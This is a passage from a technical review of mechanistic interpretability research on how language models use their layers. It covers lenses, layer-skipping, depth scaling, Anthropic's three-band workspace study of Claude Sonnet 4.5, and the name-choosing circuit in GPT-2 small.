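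In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens showed plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Patching showed that information about a relation generally started to spread to other tokens in an earlier layer when the chain was longer. This suggests that the models use more layers to combine information when there is more of it.

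The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The answers to longer chains then appeared in later layers, but the models lost their general ability to predict text. Adjusting only the attention weights preserved that ability, but the answers then appeared at about the same depth for every chain length. Curth and colleagues suggest that training can't repurpose layers that a general language model uses for other work, such as detokenization.

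The paper describes the evidence from models without this extra training as limited, but that evidence still counts against the idea that a model uses the same layers however hard the problem is. The largest models in the paper have 14 billion parameters, so the results are weaker evidence about Llama 3.1 70B.

### Early guesses and late decisions

Refining a prediction can change it substantially. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked the predictions of four models with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first translates each layer's stream into the format of the last layer. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer, and early predictions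 of rare tokens almost always changed.

Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". With little context, a common word such as "the" is the best guess, and later layers replace it with one that fits the context. To check whether the lens was biased towards common tokens, they trained it with a thousand times less weight on the most common one, but that token still dominated the early predictions.

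That check doesn't show that the model makes a guess in any useful sense. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from the contents of the stream. If the stream at layer 1 contains little information about the next word, a well-trained lens should predict a common token, even if no later layer uses that prediction. The results are good evidence about when information becomes available, but weaker evidence that the model starts with a guess and revises it.

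When information became available depended on the token:

- Words such as "the" first reached the top of the predictions around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until about layer 20.
- In three-token answers to factual questions, Pythia 6.9B needed about 27 of its 32 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

The first token of such an answer largely determines the rest, which probably explains why the others come sooner.

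For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues tested the order of events without the lens. They patched the stream from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. So the model determines which answers are allowed before it settles on one.

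A model can choose its answer to a multiple-choice question in the second half of its layers. In *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), the logit lens showed Llama 3.1 8B ranking the options at about chance until just before layer 18 of 32. On 100 commonsense questions, accuracy jumped from 24% to 63% at that layer and reached 80% by the end. In IBM's Granite model, the jump came at layer 32 of 40. The lens may miss a choice that earlier layers represent in another format, but the second half of Llama 3.1 8B still seems to do more than refine an existing answer.

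### Layers that average out each other's errors

If late layers don't build on each other, adding layers must help for another reason. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three possibilities. Layers could build increasingly abstract features. They could take small steps along a smooth path, so that more layers follow the path more exactly. Or they could each make a rough estimate of the same thing, so that their errors partly cancel.

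If the third possibility is correct, the part of the loss that comes from limited depth should be proportional to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers, so doubling the number of layers should halve it. This is because the average of $\ell$ independent errors shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error.

Liu and colleagues fitted the following formula to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes:

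$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-p} + B\,\ell^{-q} + C\,D^{-r}$$

$L$ is the loss, $m$ the width of the model, $\ell$ its number of layers, $D$ the amount of training data and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The depth exponent $q$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the predicted value of 1.

The exponent should be different if the path is smooth. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. The exponent stayed close to 1 when each layer had independent random weights.

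They rejected the idea that most layers build abstract features because of how the residual stream changes. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers turned the stream by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the stream stopped changing early. If each layer handled a different level of abstraction, the stream should have stopped changing early for more of the simple tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's number of layers.

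Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't rule out a weaker kind of composition, in which layers form groups that each compute a different function, with averaging inside each group. For example, Pythia 12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the name in the prompt, then restored the residual stream at one position and layer at a time. Restoring it at layers in either of two separate groups could bring back the right answer. A model with a few groups would still gain from extra depth mainly through averaging, because the extra layers would enlarge the existing groups rather than form new ones. The angles can't show what a layer does, and other mechanisms might produce the same exponent.

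It is also unclear why so many layers are similar, as *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes. The training method seems to be part of the reason. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models that started with a few layers and repeatedly gained copies of their middle ones. On one reasoning task, an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer, so stacking layers does not inevitably make the late ones weak. The grown models also had higher depth scores. The better of the two growing methods raised accuracy on math word problems from 13.8% to 18.6%, with no change in the loss on ordinary text.

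### What layers produce only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, approached the question from the other side, by isolating the part of a computation that disappears unless several layers are all present. Suppose layer $i$ adds $g_i(h)$ to the stream and a later layer $j$ adds $g_j$ of whatever reaches it. Let $F$ be the stream after only the listed layers have run:

$$\begin{aligned}
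F(i,j) &= h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)\\
F(i) &= h + g_i(h)\\
F(j) &= h + g_j(h)\\
F(\text{none}) &= h
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the two single-layer results from the joint one removes $h$ once too often, so it has to go back in:

$$U = F(i,j) - F(i) - F(j) + F(\text{none}) = g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

$U$ is the difference that layer $i$ makes to what layer $j$ adds. Kim and Lim call it the connected component.

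For a one-dimensional example, let $h = 1$, let layer $i$ always add 1, and let layer $j$ add $g_j(x) = \max(0, x-1)$. With both layers, the stream becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With only layer $i$ it becomes 2, and with only layer $j$ it stays at 1, because layer $j$ adds nothing to an input of 1. So $U$ = 3 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 1, and all of layer $j$'s contribution depends on layer $i$. If layer $j$ added 1 whatever its input, $U$ would be 0, even though both layers would still change the stream.

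For groups of three or more layers, the calculation also removes everything that smaller groups can explain. Kim and Lim divide the length of the result by the length of what the group's last layer adds. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage of that layer's contribution.

The ratio rose during training in all 35 combinations of model and group size tested. These covered groups of two to six neighbouring layers in five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B. In Pythia 6.9B, the ratio went from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. Pairs started well above zero, so some interaction exists even with random weights. The much larger rise for bigger groups is harder to explain without training, and in Pythia 1.4B it began only after about two billion tokens.

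Kim and Lim tested whether the connected component matters by subtracting it from the stream and measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the connected component raised perplexity more in all 35 cases. For groups of three layers in Pythia 6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For groups of four layers in Amber 7B, the factors were only 1.1 and 1.04.

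A random vector is a weak control because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction is unlikely to match anything that later layers use. A stricter control would remove a part of the same layer's output that is equally long but doesn't depend on the earlier layers. The results show that the models use what their layers produce together, but they don't show that this part matters more than the rest of what a layer adds.

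$U$ also includes some uninteresting kinds of dependence. Each layer normalises the stream before processing it, so an earlier layer can change what a later layer adds just by increasing the stream's norm. Skipping layers also produces inputs that never occurred in training, which Kim and Lim list as a limitation.

### Whether the two sides conflict

For two neighbouring layers, the two teams measured the same thing. If layer $l$ comes directly after the skipped layer $s$, Csordás's formula becomes the length of $g_l(h+g_s(h)) - g_l(h)$ divided by the length of $g_l(h+g_s(h))$, which is Kim and Lim's ratio for a pair. Csordás took the maximum over tokens and Kim and Lim took an average, but this choice can't change whether a layer is found to depend on its neighbour. The results differ because the teams used different models, layer groups of different sizes and different depths.

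In Pythia 410M, the connected components became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers, just after the first few. In six of the seven models, the highest-scoring block of four layers began somewhere in layers 1 to 5. Strong interaction in the first half fits Csordás's results well.

Pairs of layers fit less well with the idea that layers interact mainly early in the network. The highest-scoring pair was close to the end in five of the seven models, for example layers 29 and 30 of 32 in Pythia 2.8B. Csordás found that the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B make larger additions than the rest of the second half, so late layers may interact just before the output. Even so, Amber 7B is an exception to the pattern of early interaction, because its strongest blocks were near the end at every block size reported.

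In a deeper model, each layer changes the residual stream less, so skipping one of 80 layers should affect its neighbours less than skipping one of 24. If layers work in groups, as Liu and colleagues suggest, a late group could depend heavily on an earlier group without depending much on any single layer in it. Skipping one layer at a time would then make the late layers look more independent than they are. Kim and Lim's method could detect this dependence, but it needs $2^k$ partial runs for a group of $k$ layers, and their deepest models have only 32 layers.

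The apparent conflict also comes from the word "new". Csordás and colleagues mean results that later computations can build on, and their evidence that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B produces few of these is fairly good. But adjusting the next prediction is a different function from gathering information that other tokens will use. In the skipping tests, early layers affected both later tokens and the current prediction, while most late layers affected only the current prediction. The two halves therefore differ qualitatively, even if the layers within the second half do much the same work.

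## Three bands of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B show which layers affect one another, but not what the residual stream contains at each depth. The logit lens gives some idea of this, though it often produces nonsense in earlier layers. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used a new lens meant to work further from the output. The study divided the model's layers into three bands, called "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". Much of the paper compares the middle band with theories of conscious access in the brain, but the evidence about depth doesn't depend on that comparison.

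The researchers analysed 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way through the model. They place the middle band between about layer 38 and layer 92. The sampled layers are about four points apart, so the boundaries can't be more precise than that.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word along the same direction as the last layer does. An earlier layer may instead store the word along a different direction, which later layers convert before it affects the output. The Jacobian lens estimates this conversion and applies it before the unembedding. To build the lens, the researchers:

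1. ran the model on a text and recorded the residual stream at every layer;
2. calculated how a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, would change each coordinate of the final stream at that position and all later ones;
3. averaged the results over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

The second step produces matrices of derivatives, known as Jacobians, and the third reduces them to one matrix per layer:

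$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix, normalise the result and apply the unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this would be the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5, the "final" stream is the one just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the results noisier.)

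Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding's row for "orange" is (0, 1). An early layer stores the idea of an orange as (1, 0). In half of all contexts, later layers add twice the first coordinate to the second, and in the other half they leave the stream alone. Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives "orange" a score of 0, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. The average Jacobian is

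$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the Jacobian lens gives "orange" a score of 1. Multiplying the row for "orange" by $J$ gives (1, 1), the lens direction for that word at that layer. Every token in the vocabulary has such a direction at every layer.

The average removes effects specific to one text and leaves each activation's general tendency to make the model produce certain words, immediately or later. The lens can therefore show words the model never writes. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the next fragment, in the final layers.

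### Where the new lens helps

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a specific word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found this word more reliably than the logit lens in all six sets, though the margin was modest in two.

The Jacobian lens had the clearest advantage over the logit lens from about layer 38 to layer 58, making perhaps another fifth of the network readable. On one prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens gave meaningless fragments before layer 58. After that, the two lenses gave increasingly similar outputs. In roughly the first third of the model, both gave mostly noise.

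The comparison also included the tuned lens. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and skipped the intermediate step. In the first third of the network, its better predictions came almost entirely from a constant that it adds regardless of the input. If the same is true in the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, there is more reason to doubt their "guess-then-refine" account.

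When an independent researcher tried the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, it ranked the model's actual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. The lens isn't meant to predict the next token, though. In Sonnet 4.5, too, it was the worst of the three lenses at this through most of the network, although it was the best at finding intermediate words. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

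In GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. This is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over effects on later positions. It may have done worse because it measures what a small change to the stream would make more likely, which can differ from what the model is most likely to write. The test didn't look for intermediate words or bands of layers, so it doesn't show whether small models have either.

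### Five measurements of the bands

The evidence for three bands starts with five measurements, all based on the lens:

| Measurement | Before layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | One block of similar layers | A second, longer block | A small third block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero at most layers | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
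| Persistence across positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of dimensions used | Small | Large | Larger still |

**Similarity between layers** compares how two layers arrange the vocabulary. The researchers calculated how close every token's lens direction is to every other's within each layer, for example whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "tax", and then compared these patterns across layers. Two layers can score highly even if they use different directions for "cat", as long as the relationships between tokens are similar.

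**Next-token accuracy** is how often the model's top-ranked token is among the top few in the lens. **Excess kurtosis** is the kurtosis of the lens's scores minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve, so a value near zero suggests that the scores are little more than noise.

**Persistence** measures whether the top word in the lens stays the same at nearby token positions more often than it would if the positions were shuffled. A word that persists probably describes something about the passage, such as its topic, rather than the current token. The last measurement is the **share of the stream's dimensions** needed to account for most of the variation among the lens directions. When this share is small, the directions for different words are close together, and many words can't be distinguished with the lens.

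The change near the end of the network is the easier one to interpret. Around layer 92, the lens stops showing words that persist across a passage and starts showing the next token. This agrees well with Lad and colleagues, who placed their final stage, residual sharpening, in roughly the last tenth of other models. But Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band too, and that they drew the boundary after looking at the data, without a principled definition of what separates the two bands.

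### Whether the early layers are really different

The boundary at layer 38 is less certain because the lens could be failing to detect what is in the early layers. It relates each layer to the end of the network by a single average, which may be a poor summary when the two are far apart. Such a failure could account for all five early values at once, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues raise this possibility and say that the similarity between early layers doesn't settle it.

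Other methods find plenty of information in early layers. In Llama 2 7B, for example, Busigin and Pinter could predict from the stream after layer 2 whether the model would recover a split word. The early layers of Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably contain information too, even if the lens can translate little of it into words.

One piece of evidence for the early boundary uses only the model's weights, so a failure of the lens can't explain it. The researchers measured how unevenly the attention heads of one layer respond to the output directions of MLP neurons. A high score means that certain heads are specifically set up to use those directions. The score rose moderately around the start of the middle band and soon fell back to the level expected for random directions. The measurement doesn't show what the heads do with the neurons' output.

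Even if the lens works perfectly in the middle band, it describes only a small part of the stream. About 25 lens directions are active at a typical position there, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the stream after subtracting what random directions would explain. Sparse autoencoder features that don't line up with the lens directions often represent bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. The three bands describe how the wordlike part of the stream changes with depth, and the rest could follow a different pattern.

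### Three bands or five

Anthropic published invited responses to the paper from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They built the lens from only 25 texts. Comparing the layers again produced blocks, but much less clear ones. The middle of the network looked like two or three overlapping bands, which would make four or five in total.

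Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had found similar blocks of layers. In some of their models the transitions were more gradual and the blocks contained smaller blocks, and they note that sampling only some layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. The number of bands is therefore not fixed at three. Lad and colleagues counted four stages, using different measurements on smaller models.

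Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, but is not convinced by every detail of the paper's account of how this storage is organised. Nanda writes that some of those findings may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

### Blending two countries

A different experiment tests the early boundary by giving the model an input that is partly one word and partly another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country. In place of the country's embedding they inserted a mixture of two:

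$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A, and recorded the stream $h_\alpha$ at that position in every layer. Their first measurement doesn't involve the lens. It locates $h_\alpha$ along the straight line between the activations for the two pure inputs, $h_B$ and $h_A$:

$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

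The share $s$ is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A in every layer. If a layer passes on the mixture, $s$ should be close to $\alpha$, so an input that is 30% France and 70% Japan would score about 0.3. If the layer represents one country or the other, $s$ should stay near 0 until $\alpha$ reaches some threshold and then jump to nearly 1.

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38, $s$ stayed near one end of its range or the other and switched abruptly between them. The switch was about as sharp in all later layers.

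An average could hide what happens in individual sentences, so the researchers also looked at the value of $\alpha$ at which each pair was most ambiguous overall. At this value, most sentences had a share near 0.5 in early layers. In later layers, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, so the model represented one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the paper, proposed a test of this kind after reading a draft. They wanted to know whether the middle layers have an all-or-nothing response to a stimulus that changes gradually, while earlier layers change gradually with it. The Anthropic researchers then added the blending experiment, and Dehaene and Naccache agree that its results suggest this pattern. Because the test was proposed before the experiment was run, the result is more convincing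 than a pattern noticed only after the data were collected.

The change is less sudden than a boundary at layer 38 suggests. The increase in $\alpha$ needed to take the share from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The part of the stream along the two countries' lens directions also changed sooner than the rest. About halfway through the model, that part already favoured one country in most sentences, while the rest of the stream still had a share near 0.5 in many sentences.

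A gradual process could produce the same result, because neurons have thresholds and each layer might amplify a small difference until one country dominates. Blended embeddings are also unlike anything the model processed in training. The experiment is good evidence that early and middle layers treat an ambiguous word differently, but it doesn't show that a separate stage of processing begins at a particular layer.

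Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues cite two earlier findings on other models that fit this picture. Janiak and colleagues found that as an input gradually changes, middle-layer activations stay stable and then shift abruptly. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues measured how parts of a network combine information. They found a core of middle layers whose parts carry more information together than separately, between early and late layers whose parts carry more of the same information.

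### One word with two roles in the middle band

The middle band covers more than half the network, and its layers don't all use information in the same way. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence does *not* describe. In 63 cases, they removed the lens direction for the implied answer from one part of the middle band.

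Removing the "France" direction from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to answer "France" to either question. When the direction was removed from layers 38 to 54 instead, the model could still name France about as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Removing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

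This is an unusually direct example of a role changing with depth, because the word is the same and only the layers differ. In the earlier layers, the model seems to use "France" as information about the sentence, which it needs to avoid the wrong answer. In the later layers, "France" acts more like preparation to say the word. Both sets of layers are in the "workspace" band, which is another reason to doubt that all of that band's layers do the same job.

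Intermediate results also appear in the second half of the network. When Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens at the final position around layer 71. 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the same depths mattered for the answer, so the order isn't just a product of the lens. Because each number depends on the one before, this is a clear case of composition late in a network.

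Csordás and colleagues found little sign of such late steps in Llama 3.1 70B, but the two results don't directly conflict. Their depth score for harder problems included only effects on later tokens, so it would miss a chain of steps completed at a single position. The models also differ greatly, and Opus 4.5 may be able to do more arithmetic without writing out the steps.

Nanda couldn't reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen, perhaps because of an experimental mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions that chain two facts, swapping the intermediate concept for another in Sonnet 4.5 took effect about 17 points earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model works out the intermediate concept first. But in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that their intermediate concepts and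 answers, such as France and Paris, were too closely related to separate.

### Which directions the next MLP amplifies

If the middle layers share information through lens directions, later parts of the network should respond to those directions more strongly than to others. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took a vector $v$ of length 1 at one layer, fed it into the MLP of the next layer, and compared the length of the output with the median for random vectors:

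$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\text{median over random } r \text{ of } \|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r)\|}$$

A gain of 1 means that the MLP responds to a direction no more strongly than to a random one. For lens directions, the median gain was about 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it, and fell again near the output. For the output directions of single neurons in the preceding layer, the median gain stayed near 1 throughout.

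The measurement is approximate because an MLP normally receives a whole residual stream, and its response to one direction can depend on the others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives a factor of about a hundred for some parts of the network. That factor refers to how many components connect to the lens directions, so it doesn't contradict the tenfold gain.

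The weights of MLP neurons suggest that more of them read from the lens directions early in the middle band and write to them late in the band. The researchers sorted sparse autoencoder features into six equal groups by how closely each feature matched a few lens directions. They then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. Early in the middle band, the group closest to the lens directions contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the furthest group for only 6%. Output weights followed the same pattern, but most strongly late in the band.

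Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study consciousness in AI systems, question how much we can learn from the strong influence of the lens directions. The lens selects directions because they affect the output, so they could have large effects inside the network even if they have little else in common. They point out that each direction might work through a separate mechanism. The low gain in early layers partly answers this objection, because the lens selects directions the same way there. But if the lens fails in those layers, its directions there may be close to random, and a gain of 1 would be unsurprising.

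### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Single neurons have a gain of about 1, which means that the next MLP typically responds to one neuron's output no more strongly than to a random direction. Probably, many neurons each add a small amount along a shared direction, and later neurons respond to the total. This matters for anyone who studies a network neuron by neuron, because the output of one neuron is probably not a complete signal to the next layer.

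A survey of individual neurons could then miss much of what the middle layers represent, because the stream could contain "France" without any single neuron responding clearly to it. Dehaene and Naccache, comparing the model with the brain, note that their theory predicts specialised cells for sharing information, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 the neurons that contribute to the lens directions also carry everything else.

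Neurons can still be a useful unit, since an MLP does its calculations in them. The gain is a median, so some neurons may well write in directions that the next layer amplifies. A small group of neurons can also produce a result together, as Arora and colleagues found for singular and plural verbs. But in the middle layers, directions to which many neurons contribute are probably a better guide than single neurons to what one layer passes on to the next.

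## Why removing one component misleads, shown on GPT-2 small's choice of a name

Researchers can also study attention heads, which are far less numerous than neurons. GPT-2 small has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers, so each can be tested individually. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this to explain how the model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, with those in later layers depending on those in earlier ones. But when they removed the three heads that contributed most to the answer, the model did almost as well as before.

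Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words are also possible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of just 79.7% on its own sentences of this type, possibly because its scoring is stricter.

### How a later head uses an earlier one

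An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream. At the position it writes to, $i$, it computes a query $q_i$. At that position and every earlier one, $j$, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Each is the stream at that position multiplied by a matrix that training sets. The head's output is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_O v_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

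where $d$ is the length of the query vector and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. If the query matches the key at position $j$ well, the weight $a_{ij}$ is large, and researchers say that the head attends to $j$. The head then copies mostly from there.

Because the stream contains what earlier heads wrote, those heads can affect a later head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition:

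- An earlier head can change the query, and so which positions the later head attends to.
- It can change the key at some position, and so whether the later head attends to that position.
- It can change the value, and so what the later head copies.

The smallest useful example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later repeats "Mary". A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the residual stream at "Smith" records that "Mary" came before it. At the second "Mary", the induction head's query matches the key at "Smith", which contains this information. The induction head therefore attends to "Smith" and raises that token's score.

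This is key composition, and it needs two layers. In a one-layer model, the key at "Smith" could depend only on that token and its position. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without MLPs and found induction heads only in those with at least two layers. These induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. But in the two-layer model they examined most closely, most heads weren't substantially involved in composition.

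### The name circuit by depth

The circuit in GPT-2 small uses all three kinds of composition. The table lists its heads, counting layers from 0.

| Heads | Layers | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | 2 | Copy "John" to the next position, "went" |
| Induction | 5, 6 | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
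| Inhibition | 7, 8 | 4 | Bring information about the repetition to the last position |
| Name movers | 9, 10 | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10, 11 | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 9–11 | 8 | Mostly supply the name when the name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name in one step, while the induction heads take two because they rely on keys that the previous-token heads have changed. An induction head would usually make "went" more likely as the next word, but here later heads mainly use its output to locate the first "John".

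The inhibition heads copy this marker from the second "John" to the end of the sentence (value composition). There the marker changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the link between the inhibition heads and the name movers by patching in the inhibition heads' output from altered sentences. This output contains two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first appeared. Let $t$ be 1 if the name signal is normal, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed, and let $p$ be 1 or −1 for a normal or reversed position signal. The gap between the two names' scores was then approximately

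$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Position therefore matters more than the name. Reversing both signals changed the gap from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" became the more likely choice. Since the name movers were unchanged, this is strong evidence that they depend on the earlier heads.

The longest chain in the circuit passes through four heads at increasing depths, each with a different function. The last two steps are in the second half of the network. Csordás and colleagues found little composition in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, but with only 12 layers, GPT-2 small may have too few to finish the chain earlier.

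Knowing the circuit also helps predict mistakes. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should make it err more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

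### Faithful but incomplete

To check whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's gap between the two names, which is a measure of its faithfulness.

The MLPs stayed in place, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads do. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task.

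Completeness is a stricter test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. The effects were nearly the same for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, a difference almost as large as the original gap. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that researchers have found every part that matters.

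### Four paths through two layers

The results of removing heads are easier to interpret after writing out the routes that information can take. Take a two-layer residual network and suppose that the layers are linear, so that they multiply the stream by matrices $A$ and $B$. For an attention layer, this is exact if the attention weights stay fixed and one ignores normalisation. Starting from the embedding $x$, the final stream is

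$$(1+B)(1+A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx$$

Ferrando and colleagues describe the four terms as paths. One goes straight from the embedding to the output, two go through a single layer each, and one goes through both layers. A third layer $C$ would multiply all four terms by $(1+C)$, so each path would appear once without $C$ and once with it. Each added component doubles the number of paths, so $n$ components give $2^n$ paths, the number Veit and colleagues counted for residual networks. GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs give $2^{24}$ paths, or nearly 17 million.

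Most of these paths may contribute very little. Elhage and colleagues estimated that the paths through both layers of their two-layer model made only a small contribution. Their test held the attention weights fixed, so it didn't count the composition through keys that makes induction heads work.

In this expansion, the direct effect of the first layer is the term $Ax$, which reaches the output without passing through the second layer. Its indirect effect is $BAx$. Removing the first layer removes both terms, so ablation measures the total effect, $Ax + BAx$.

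Removing the second layer removes $Bx + BAx$, so the term $BAx$ counts towards both layers. This is why the effects of removing components one at a time generally don't add up to the effect of removing them together, even in a network this simple.

In a real, nonlinear model, researchers measure a component's direct effect by changing its output while holding all other components' outputs at their normal values. Only components at the last token position can directly affect the next word, because anything computed at an earlier position must pass through a later attention head to reach that position. The duplicate-token heads act at an earlier position, so they have no direct effect on the choice of "Mary", even though they help to produce it.

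Direct and indirect effects change with depth in larger models too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. Removing early layers had large effects that were almost entirely indirect, while removing the last layers had only direct effects. This pattern partly follows from the layers' positions, since few layers come after the last ones.

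### Testing one connection at a time

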